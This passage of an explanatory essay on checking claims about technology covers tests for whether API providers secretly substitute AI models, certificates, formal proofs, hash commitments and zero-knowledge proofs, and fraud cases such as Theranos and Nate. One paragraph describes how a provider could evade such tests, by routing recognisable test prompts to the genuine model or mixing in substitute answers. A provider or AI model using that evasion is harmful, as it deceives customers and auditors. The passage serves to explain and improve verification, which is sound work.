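Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical method for doing so. The tester sends the same prompts to both sources many times and counts how many positions in two answers contain the same character. The tester then combines the average counts:

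distance = matches within source A + matches within source B − 2 × matches between A and B

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 12 places on average, but answers from different sources match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To see whether chance could explain a distance that large, the tester shuffles all the answers, splits them into two random groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If hardly any random split gives a distance of 6 or more, the sources probably differ.

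With about ten answers to each of 25 prompts, the method detected changes such as compressed weights or hidden watermarks in a median of 77% of trials. It nearly always caught a switch to an unrelated model, but caught some switches between related Llama models only about 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, spending less than a dollar on each test. Eleven gave answers measurably different from those produced by Meta's published files. A provider may have compressed the model or set an option wrongly, so a difference does not prove fraud.

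Dishonest providers can also try to evade such tests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, point out that a provider could recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model, or randomly mix answers from the genuine model and a substitute. Asking a model its name is little help, because the provider can instruct it to give a different one.

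Unofficial resellers seem to be a particular problem. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 187 research papers that had used such services, and tested 24 model offerings from three resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprinting test, which compares answers to special prompts with those of known models. One offering sold as OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The two models score within two points of each other on a set of graduate-level science questions, so that benchmark would not have revealed the switch. They differ more on competition mathematics, where the genuine GPT-4o-mini scores 14% and Qwen 3%.

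Zhang and colleagues also tested the methods on services they had set up themselves, so they knew the right answers. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, while Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged about 5% and missed 19%. They tried only three substitutions, so the error rates could be quite different for others. A field study in *KBF* (2026) compared resellers with official services and flagged 7 of 28 offerings as inconsistent.

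A provider that replaces only some answers is harder to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, calculates how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to shift all the answers together, so the method first adjusts for any shift common to the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look out of place. On 26 services that appeared honest, it raised a false alarm at most 7% of the time. The table shows how often it detected substitutes for one model, Qwen3.8-27B, using 200 requests under ordinary settings.

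| Substitute | 5% of answers replaced | 10% replaced | 25% replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated model (DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash) | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Smaller model from the same family | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous version, from the developer's own platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

In a stricter version of the experiment with short answers, Model Equality Testing detected none of the 10% substitutions after the researchers adjusted it to tolerate honest differences in settings. But even API-TAIL nearly always missed the previous version of Qwen when the answers came from the developer's own platform. API-TAIL also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

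For a closed model, the tester can save a few hundred answers to ordinary-looking prompts during the original test, then later send the same prompts from a normal customer account and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the company may only have updated the model, but it should then be able to say when. Cai and colleagues suggest a stronger check, in which secure hardware certifies which model is running. The provider would have to install the hardware and let customers check the certificates.

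### Who pays the tester

The company making a claim often chooses and pays the outside tester, as Subquadratic did when it hired Appen to test SubQ. Even an honest tester can produce misleading evidence, because the company may choose an easy test, or commission several tests and publish only a favourable report.

Companies can fairly reply that there may be nobody else to pay for a test. A start-up's first customers may be too small to fund one, most journalists have no budget for it, and a competitor would have reasons to want the system to fail. Ignoring every test funded by the company making the claim would leave many true claims with no outside evidence.

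The contract can remove much of the company's influence over the test. The company should pay in full before the test, let the tester choose the tasks, and agree to publication on a fixed date whatever the result. The report should list any earlier tests of the same product and include the raw answers. If the company can block publication, readers should give a favourable report much less weight.

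Governments can also pay for tests of the most important systems, as Britain does through its AI Security Institute, which tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. But governments and buyers can have interests of their own. Britain had helped to sell the GT200, and Thai generals defended the device after spending heavily on it. Mochán and Ramírez-Solís report that Mexico's army turned down an earlier offer of a scientific test, citing its purchase contract.

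A buyer usually has the best reasons to want the truth before signing, and should make sure the contract allows testing. The Nation reports that the Thai army later paid a state science agency 7.57 million baht to check its GT200s again. That was less than 1% of what Thai agencies had spent on the devices, so testing them before the first large order would have been a bargain even at that price.

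Outside testers can have a conflict of interest even when they aren't paid a fee. Percy Liang, who helped develop Model Equality Testing, had co-founded Together AI, one of the companies in the audit. All of its services passed. Gao and colleagues disclosed the connection and said they had shared nothing with any of the companies before publication. ARC Prize's examination of Sapient's model had a similar weakness. The researcher who led it works for Ndea, an AI company that could compete with Sapient and whose founders also started ARC Prize. Both teams published their code, so a sceptical reader can repeat the work.

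## Results anyone can check, and evidence kept secret

Some results don't need a trusted tester, because anyone can check them. Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but only a minute to check that 83 × 97 is right. An answer like this is a certificate, an output that others can check without trusting whoever produced it. A sham system can hardly ever produce a valid certificate, so a certificate can be much stronger evidence than a pass on a blind test. Certificates are harder to use when the result is dangerous, such as a way to break into computers. In such cases, companies have tried to prove they have a result without revealing it, with mixed success.

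### A counterexample in three lines

Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from a post on X by Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. According to Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, the problem had been open since 1939, and Alpöge settled it on 19 July 2026.

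The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, the map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks small volumes nearby. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, the map is reversible close to that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the first one everywhere.

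Alpöge's map turns the numbers *x*, *y* and *z* into three others:

*f*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*f*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) explains that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give the output (−1/4, 0, 0). The map can't be reversed, because that output could have come from any of the three inputs.

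A reader can check the three inputs by hand. For the second, *f*₃ is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as claimed. The determinant takes more algebra, but ordinary mathematical software can compute it almost instantly. Finding the map was far harder. Three polynomials of these degrees can have a total of 239 coefficients, and if each were a whole number from −12 to 12, there would be about 10³³⁴ combinations to try. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify and that nobody was likely to have found it by brute force.

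Within a day, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had confirmed the result with a separate proof-checking program (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026). None of this required trusting Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. John D. Cook reports in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) that when he asked Claude about the counterexample a couple of days later, it wrongly replied that none existed.

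The certificate proves only that the conjecture is false in three dimensions (and in higher ones, by adding variables that the map leaves unchanged). The two-dimensional case is still open. The numbers would be equally valid if a person had found them, so they are not evidence that an AI did. Van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, wrote in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) that it was not at all clear how Alpöge had found the map, and set out to show how someone could have found it without AI.

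### What a proof checker guarantees

Many mathematical claims have no certificate this short. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and a prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a flow can break down, reaching infinite speeds, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Few people could check it by reading it, but a computer had checked it.

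Programs such as Lean and Isabelle can turn a long proof into a certificate that a computer can check. A person or an AI model writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language. The program accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. A small core program, which specialists have examined closely, usually does the final check, so errors in the rest of the software are unlikely to let a false proof through. A reader should also check that the proof has no gaps or extra axioms. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses.

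A proof checker guarantees that the formal theorem follows from the axioms, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal theorem matches the advertised one. Suppose an author writes the Navier–Stokes problem as "some smooth flow reaches infinite speed in a finite time" and forgets to require the fluid's energy to be finite. Then the fluid could fill all of space and move in one direction at speed 1 ÷ (1 − *t*) everywhere, pushed by a pressure that falls steadily in that direction. The speed becomes infinite at time *t* = 1. This flow satisfies the equations, so a proof checker would accept a proof a few lines long, but that proof would not solve the real problem.

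Even correctly stated theorems can be easy to confuse. The headline "AI proves that fluids can blow up" would fit two different results. The prize problem allows an outside force, so OpenAI's theorem answers it, but the theorem doesn't show whether a fluid can reach infinite speed without one. On 20 November, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can, also in a form that a computer can check, as Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

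Without a certificate, a result can take longer to check than to find. In July 2026 Anthropic published two attacks on cryptographic methods, both found mostly by its model Claude Mythos Preview. One weakens HAWK, a proposed method of signing digital messages. It recovers keys from a deliberately weakened version of HAWK within hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it works. The other improves on earlier attacks on a version of the widely used cipher AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. It would need 2¹⁰⁵ specially chosen messages, so nobody can run it. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

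The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in *some notes about anthropics new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that checking results has become the bottleneck, because models are much better at producing results that look real than results that are real. Formal proofs can help, but Green warns that they are very sensitive to how the theorem is stated, and that experts often have to check the statement.

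### Who had the idea

A valid proof also doesn't show where its ideas came from. Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the Navier–Stokes method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had used the company's coding tool in the two months before the announcement, but OpenAI says his prompts couldn't have influenced its model. KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) also covers the dispute.

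OpenAI's internal messages, its instructions to its agents and the agents' records could show whether a person suggested the method or the agents found it themselves, which a proof checker can't. Similar records would help test any claim that an AI worked alone. When Anthropic published the AES attack, it released some of the prompts and part of Mythos Preview's reasoning. Most of the prompts only encouraged the model in general terms to keep looking for something new. Outsiders can't be sure that the company left out nothing important, but its account is specific enough that a former employee could contradict it if it were false.

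A proof can be valid without being new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this a "dramatic misrepresentation". The site's label "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in papers that other mathematicians had already published, and Weil deleted the post.

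GPT-5's search was useful because it found papers that Bloom had missed. But Weil had announced the results of a literature search as original mathematics. Checking the proofs would not have exposed the mistake, because a proof can be correct without being new. Somebody who knew the field had to compare the answers with earlier work. AI systems later solved several of Erdős's problems that really were open, so it would also have been a mistake to dismiss later claims because of this one.

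### Sealing a document with a hash

A hash commitment could help with part of a dispute over credit. It lets people prove later that they had a document by a certain date without showing it to anyone at the time. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma changes the string completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A researcher can use one as follows:

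1. Write the document and add a long random number at the end. Without the number, somebody who guessed the text could confirm the guess by hashing it.
2. Calculate the hash and publish it somewhere that other people can date, such as a newspaper or a public archive.
3. When secrecy is no longer necessary, publish the document with its random number.
4. Anyone can then hash the document and compare the result with the string published earlier.

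If the strings match, the document existed by that date and nobody has altered it since. If Buckmaster and Alpöge had published the hash of a detailed draft in August, they could have proved that they had the method before OpenAI's announcement, but not that OpenAI had heard of it.

The hash fixes the text and the date, but the text may be false, or it may be one of many. Somebody could commit to 1,024 documents, one for each possible result of ten coin tosses, and reveal only the correct one after the tosses. A public list of all commitments, including those the author later withdraws, guards against this.

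### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used hash commitments when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said the model was too dangerous to release to everyone. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including large software companies. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In one experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working attacks, compared with two by the company's previous best model. Carlini and colleagues also said they had found thousands of other serious flaws but could not describe them, because over 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unrepaired.

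The evidence from Carlini and colleagues varied in quality. Some flaws were already public, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, so outsiders could examine them. Anyone with the right input can confirm many of these flaws by making the program crash. For other flaws, the researchers gave only a vague description and a hash of a document they promised to publish within 135 days of reporting the flaw. For the thousands of remaining flaws, readers had to rely on a sample of 198 reports. Experts hired by Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them.

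*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie on the blog Schneier on Security, compared this to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged code that was fine, and if a model raises thousands of false alarms, many skilled people are needed to sort through them. The essay also noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models. However, Aisle had shown those models the relevant pieces of code, which makes its result less damaging than it sounds, because finding the right piece in a large program is much of the work.

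The UK AI Security Institute provided a better check in April by running its own test. It gave Mythos Preview a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. The model completed all 32 in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. With only 10 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the simulated network had no defenders. Still, outsiders had confirmed that the model could carry out a long attack without help. The test didn't cover false alarms or the thousands of undisclosed flaws.

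Anthropic has since published more of the missing numbers. The table gives the totals from its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) on 2 November 2026. These cover all Claude models, so they don't show how much Mythos Preview contributed.

| Stage | Number | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 | No outside firm has reviewed most of them |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | Anthropic hired the firms and prioritises serious flaws |
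| Judged valid | 6,009 (94.2%) | Includes flaws that others had already reported |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | 3,225 went without an outside check |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | Replying to a report doesn't mean agreeing with it |
| Patched | 629 | Repairs take a long time |

The 94.2% is a partial answer to the question about false alarms. But the firms did not review a random sample, and in April Anthropic was using the model to filter its own reports before people saw them. If only half of the 31,590 unreviewed findings were real, the overall rate would be about 57%. "Valid" also includes real faults that a maintainer may never repair, for instance because they are in code users can't normally reach.

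Anthropic says the number of patches is a more reliable measure, though a slow one. This is reasonable, because maintainers have little reason to spend time fixing flaws that don't exist. The 629 patches are strong evidence that Claude models find many real flaws, and the published examples include one rated critical in OpenSSL, a program that protects much of the internet's traffic. The patches are weaker evidence for the claim in April that thousands of the flaws were serious, since many of the published examples are rated medium or low.

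The dashboard also lists 7,349 hash commitments, and withdrawn ones stay on the list, so Anthropic can't quietly remove its mistakes. The dates are less reliable because Anthropic takes them from its own records and acknowledges that a date can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash. Readers can get firm dates by saving copies of the list.

### Proving a result without revealing it

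A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a hash commitment, because it shows that a statement about a secret is true. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. He then shows them to you again, and you say whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would guess right half the time, so the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. Your friend ends up convinced that the colours differ but still doesn't know which ball is red.

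Bischoff explains in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that such a proof is possible for anything that has an ordinary checkable proof. In March 2026 Google used one for a result about quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that breaking the elliptic curve cryptography behind Bitcoin would take about a twentieth as many physical qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) as earlier estimates. Google withheld the circuits, the lists of operations the computer would carry out, because it feared they would help attackers. But a false estimate could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies, so Google wanted outsiders to be able to check the numbers.

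Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* describes how the check worked. Google wrote a program for an ordinary computer that tested a circuit for one crucial step of the attack by running it on 9,024 random inputs. The program stopped if any answer was wrong. It also counted the circuit's qubits and its Toffoli gates, which are operations that are especially resource-intensive for a quantum computer. Google ran the program on its secret circuit using software that produced a zero-knowledge proof of what the program did. Anyone could use the proof to confirm, without seeing the circuit, that some circuit had passed the test within the stated limits on qubits and Toffoli gates.

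The attack can tolerate rare failures, so random testing was good enough here even though it doesn't prove that a circuit is right on every input. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have practically no chance of passing all 9,024 tests, and one that failed on 0.1% would pass about once in 8,000 tries.

The weakness was in Google's program. Keegan Ryan of the security company Trail of Bits found that it didn't check whether each operation in the circuit had a valid code. With certain invalid codes, the program carried out a Toffoli gate without counting it. It also allowed one qubit to be both an input and the output of the same gate, which let a circuit erase information in a way no quantum computer can. Ryan used these bugs to forge a proof that he had a better circuit.

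| Circuit | Qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewest gates | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Google, fewest qubits | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Ryan's forgery | 1,164 | 0 reported, about 6 million in fact |

The forgery passed Google's original check, and nothing in the proof distinguished it from a real breakthrough. An expert would have known that zero gates was impossible, but Ryan could have chosen a believable number instead. The zero-knowledge mathematics correctly proved that the program had accepted a circuit, just as Lean checks a proof of whatever theorem somebody has typed in. In both cases, people still have to check that what was proved is what they wanted to know. Google has since fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect Google's scientific claims. Ryan could find the bugs only because Google had published the program and detailed instructions.

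Better evidence came about two months after Google's announcement, when the French researcher André Schrottenloher published his own circuits. According to *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (Ivezic, 2026), they need about 1.5% more qubits than Google's but 11% fewer Toffoli gates. Anyone can inspect them, so there is no longer much reason to doubt that Google had what it claimed.

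Craig Gidney, the Google researcher who found the original improvement, congratulated Schrottenloher in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026). Gidney had not expected the secret to last a year, because the team's earlier papers already contained the main idea. He now favours publishing openly, and gives three reasons why secrecy is likely to fail in future too. Announcing a secret result draws far more people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals or hostile governments can also learn from a public proof whom to threaten for the answer.

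Gidney's case is strong for results that build on published work, as most do. But the proof gave defenders believable numbers two months before they could have had Schrottenloher's circuits. If a quantum computer able to run those circuits had already existed, the delay would have been more valuable, but Gidney's warning about threats would also have been much more serious.

### When only governments have seen the method

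On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026) that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement included no certificate, hash or zero-knowledge proof. The companies said they had told the US government and were withholding their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. They did not name the affected algorithms, but said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers.

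Governments had commented first. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to move to the newer standards faster. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that the recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use, but were a "significant threat" together with quantum computing. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists, "That discovery is new, and that discovery is valid."

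This confirmation is substantial evidence, because these agencies employ people who can judge such work and would lose credibility with the organisations they advise if they raised a false alarm. If the companies had invented the weaknesses or made a simple mistake, the agencies would probably not have backed them in public. The companies have also acted on their own warning by bringing forward the replacement of their older cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. This is expensive, though they would have had to do it eventually.

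But the confirmations are less independent than they look. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Whitehouse said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. The Americans had learned of it from the companies, which also consulted the US government about what to disclose. Whitehouse did not say whether British experts had checked the mathematics themselves. Both agencies were already pressing organisations to adopt the newer standards, so the news suited their existing advice.

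"Valid" attacks also vary widely in how practical they are. Suppose breaking a cipher should take 2¹²⁸ operations. An attack that needs 2¹²⁰ is 256 times faster and could be new and valid, but nobody could carry it out. One that needs 2⁶⁰ would be within reach of a government. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that neither the companies nor the US government has said whether the flaws merely weaken the mathematics or break it completely. Meanwhile, people online have speculated that common forms of encryption have already failed and that banks will be in danger within days or weeks.

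The missing details left people unsure even which discovery the agencies meant. Anthropic had published separate research the same week on possible weaknesses in two of the newer standards, and early coverage connected the NSA's warning with that work. Whitehouse said the two findings were "not in the same ballpark", and the companies later confirmed that they were unrelated.

The agencies have also not publicly confirmed how much of the work AI did, and the public still has only the companies' word for it. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. A specialist can read an attack and judge whether it works, but would need the companies' records to find out how much people guided the models.

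The companies could offer more evidence without publishing a method. They could publish hashes of their papers now, which would let them prove later what they had found and roughly when. If an attack works in practice, they could also break a key chosen by an outsider, perhaps a shortened one. That would be as convincing as Alpöge's three inputs. But it would also reveal which algorithm is weak, and Gidney's experience suggests that others would soon find out why.

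A bank or hospital that still uses older cryptography doesn't need to wait for such evidence. It will have to replace those systems anyway, so acting on a false warning would mainly mean paying for the replacement sooner, while ignoring a true one could expose its records. An investor can't yet use what the companies or agencies have published to find out whether a particular product is at risk.

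## Company records, witnesses and court cases

Government backing for a secret technology is weak evidence if officials never tested it. In December 2003 President George W. Bush grounded or turned back a series of flights bound for the United States because the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) believed that a programmer's software had found coded flight numbers in broadcasts by the news network Al Jazeera. In this case and several later ones, technical tests missed the problem or never took place, and the best evidence came from company records, former employees and customers.

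### Dennis Montgomery's hidden codes

The programmer, Dennis Montgomery, had founded a Nevada company called eTreppid with the investor Warren Trepp. *Dubious Deal, Cloaked by National Security Claim* (Lichtblau and Risen, 2011) reports that for a few months the CIA considered the decoder its most important and sensitive tool, and that officials discussed shooting down airliners. Montgomery and his associates eventually received more than $20 million in government contracts.

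French officials, upset about their grounded flights, had engineers examine the method. According to *How a Reno casino con man duped the CIA* (Daub, 2014), the engineers concluded that the broadcast image had too few pixels to contain hidden messages. This resembles the counting argument against Jan Sloot, but the publicly known version is weaker, because two letters and three digits take only about 20 bits, which thousands of pixels could carry as tiny changes in brightness. The French finding may rule out a readable number or bar code in the picture, but not every possible code.

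A blind test would have been more convincing. Testers could have planted codes in some recordings, left others clean and asked Montgomery which were which. Waiting to see whether the warnings came true could not replace such a test, because nobody would expect an attack on flights the government had grounded, whether or not the warning was genuine.

CIA officials came to believe that the technology was fake, but they apparently didn't tell the military's Special Operations Command, which had a contract with eTreppid. A warning could have stopped the spending. In 2006 Montgomery's co-workers told the FBI that he had rigged demonstrations of another product, which supposedly recognised objects in video. *Montgomery v. Risen* (Contreras, 2016), a court opinion, describes one alleged trick, in which Montgomery stood in a field with a toy bazooka and used a hidden phone to signal an employee indoors,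 who pressed a key that put a picture of a bazooka on the visiting officers' screen. Montgomery denies this, and says that his former employees lied and that the Air Force verified his tests.

The Air Force approved another $3 million deal in 2009. Its contracting officer had written that if other agencies examined the deal, "we are all toast." The Air Force cancelled the contract that May because the company had not met its expectations.

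No judge ever saw the software work. When Montgomery sued the journalist James Risen for calling it a hoax, the court ordered Montgomery to hand it over. He argued that it was classified and never produced it. He had already refused in an earlier lawsuit in Nevada, where the judge imposed a penalty of $2,500 a day. In *Montgomery v. Risen* (Pillard, 2017), the appeal court found reason to doubt that the software was classified and upheld the judgment against him. Montgomery had to show that Risen's statements were false and offered almost no evidence, so he lost without the court deciding that the software was fake. But John Brennan, who in 2003 ran a US centre for sharing intelligence about terrorism, told the Senate ten years later that officials had found the technology was not a source of accurate information.

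### What Theranos showed its visitors

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and claimed that its device could run fast, accurate blood tests on a few drops from a fingertip. Theranos developed 300 tests for small samples, but its own device, the Edison, ran only 12 of them, according to Judge Jacqueline Nguyen (2025) in *United States v. Holmes*. The laboratory ran the rest on other manufacturers' machines, some of which it had modified.

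A blind test on samples sent to Theranos could easily have missed the company's use of conventional machines, because those machines would have got most of the results right. To detect it, a tester needed to run the Edison in an outside laboratory or see records of which machine had tested each sample.

In demonstrations, Theranos put important visitors in a room with one of its devices and let them believe that it was testing their blood. The device was actually running a "null protocol", which tested nothing, while staff secretly ran some of the samples on another company's machine. Theranos tested the blood of visiting executives from the pharmacy chain Walgreens this way in August 2013, shortly before its service opened in Walgreens shops.

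### What Walgreens and the investors asked for

In 2010 Holmes sent Walgreens what she called independent reports on the technology from Pfizer and two other drug companies. Theranos had written the reports, and Holmes later admitted adding the companies' logos herself. Pfizer had found Theranos's answers to its technical questions evasive and had no meaningful business with it after 2008. Walgreens could have learned this by calling Pfizer.

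Walgreens hired a laboratory consultant, Kevin Hunter, who visited Theranos with Walgreens executives on 24 August 2010, according to an extract from John Carreyrou's book *Bad Blood*. Carreyrou reports that Holmes would not show the visitors her laboratory and turned down Hunter's proposal to compare Theranos's results with a hospital's. Hunter advised caution, but a Walgreens executive worried that a rival chain would sign a deal with Theranos and the device would turn out to be real.

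The following spring Holmes took a device and binders of data to Johns Hopkins University. A scientist there said his researchers would need to test the device in their own laboratory, according to California Healthline's *Beginning Days Of Walgreens-Theranos Partnership In The Spotlight*. That test never took place, and Johns Hopkins relied on information from Theranos.

The investment fund Partner Fund Management (PFM) tried harder than most investors to check Theranos's claims. In January 2014 it sent the company two pages of questions about what the technology could do, and Theranos answered that there were no limitations. PFM's managing partner went to a Walgreens shop for a test, and staff took blood from a vein instead of a fingertip. Holmes and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, the company's president, falsely assured him that Theranos's own device had still run the test. PFM invested $96.1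 million after two months of due diligence, Fortune (2016) reports. Its questions were good, but it put them to the people who had most reason to lie, and their answers could not show whether the company was genuine because a sham company would have given the same ones.

Other people and documents could have contradicted several of the claims that investors heard.

| What investors heard | What was true | How to check |
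|---|---|---|
| Drug companies had validated the device | They had not, and had not approved the use of their logos | Call Pfizer |
| Theranos had earned about $200 million from military work | It had earned about $290,000 from military-linked organisations | Compare contracts with bank statements |
| The army used the device on the battlefield | It never did | Call the Department of Defense |
| Theranos made all its own analysers | It ran most kinds of test on other companies' machines | Read the equipment invoices |
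| The Walgreens partnership was growing | Walgreens had cut its target for 2015 from 500 shops to 200 | Call Walgreens |

Theranos promised Walgreens that fewer than 10% of customers would need a needle in the arm, but the figure never fell below 40%. An investor, or anyone else, could have tested the promise by asking ten customers as they left the shops. On average, at least four would have mentioned a needle. At the promised rate, four or more out of ten would do so only about 1% of the time.

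The company's accounts differed even more from what investors had heard. Theranos had no revenue in 2012 or 2013, and by November 2013 it had about $15 million left and was spending up to $2 million a week. Lisa Peterson, who handled a $100 million investment for the DeVos family, later testified that her firm had been careful not to upset Holmes by checking too much, because it feared losing its invitation to invest.

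### How staff and a reporter exposed Theranos

Medical laboratories regularly test samples with known results and log how their machines perform. Erika Cheung, who worked in Theranos's laboratory from October 2013, saw the Edison fail these checks at an alarming rate. Her colleague Tyler Shultz, whose grandfather was on the board, took similar concerns directly to Holmes. The laboratory's director, Adam Rosendorff, resigned in November 2014 because he felt he could no longer vouch for the results.

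All three spoke to John Carreyrou, then a reporter at the Wall Street Journal. Holmes and Balwani identified his sources and tried to silence them by threatening to sue. They also tried to ensure that Carreyrou would get a finger-prick test if he visited a Walgreens, which is a good reason for reporters to do such tests anonymously.

In October 2015 The Wall Street Journal reported that Theranos did the vast majority of its tests on traditional machines. The company disputed the newspaper's figure of 15 tests for its own device, the Edison, but wouldn't give the right one, citing "trade secrets". The number would not have helped a competitor build anything. The Edison actually ran only 12 tests, fewer than the newspaper had reported.

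Federal inspectors arrived unannounced that autumn and found problems that put patients in "immediate jeopardy". Theranos later cancelled all 50,000 to 60,000 results that its own device produced in 2014 and 2015. According to Fortune (2016), Walgreens says it learned from the media about 31,000 cancelled results affecting its customers.

In 2018 Holmes settled civil fraud charges brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), agreeing to pay a penalty and give up voting control of the company. A jury convicted her in January 2022 on four counts of defrauding investors or conspiring to do so. It acquitted her of defrauding patients and could not agree on three other counts. Another jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts he faced, including those about patients. An appeals court upheld both sets of convictions in February 2025, and again that December in an amended opinion by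 Nguyen. Holmes has reportedly been approved to move to a halfway house in August 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year*).

### Nate's automation dashboard

Nate, founded in 2018, sold an app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that the AI succeeded between 93% and 97% of the time and raised more than $42 million, according to the SEC's complaint, which Nisli summarises for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal.

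The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* that the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent" and that hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines secretly completed the purchases. Saniger had bought AI technology and hired data scientists to develop it, but it never worked consistently. In late 2021 he allegedly told his engineers to write simple bots for some transactions, although he had repeatedly said that Nate didn't use bots. Even if the bots had increased automation, they would not have made the claim about AI true.

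A demonstration would not have exposed this. The SEC alleges that engineers processed orders by hand while investors watched. According to the indictment, Nate had a dashboard showing its automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it and told employees that the figures were a trade secret. As at Theranos, disclosing a percentage would not have helped a competitor copy the technology. An investor who insisted on seeing the dashboard and compared it with the call centre's invoices would have had the answer in an afternoon.

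In June 2022, nearly three years before Saniger was charged, The Information claimed that people were doing the work (Fortune, 2025). Nate failed to complete its next funding round and dissolved in January 2023. Saniger is presumed innocent unless a court convicts him.

### AllHere's customers

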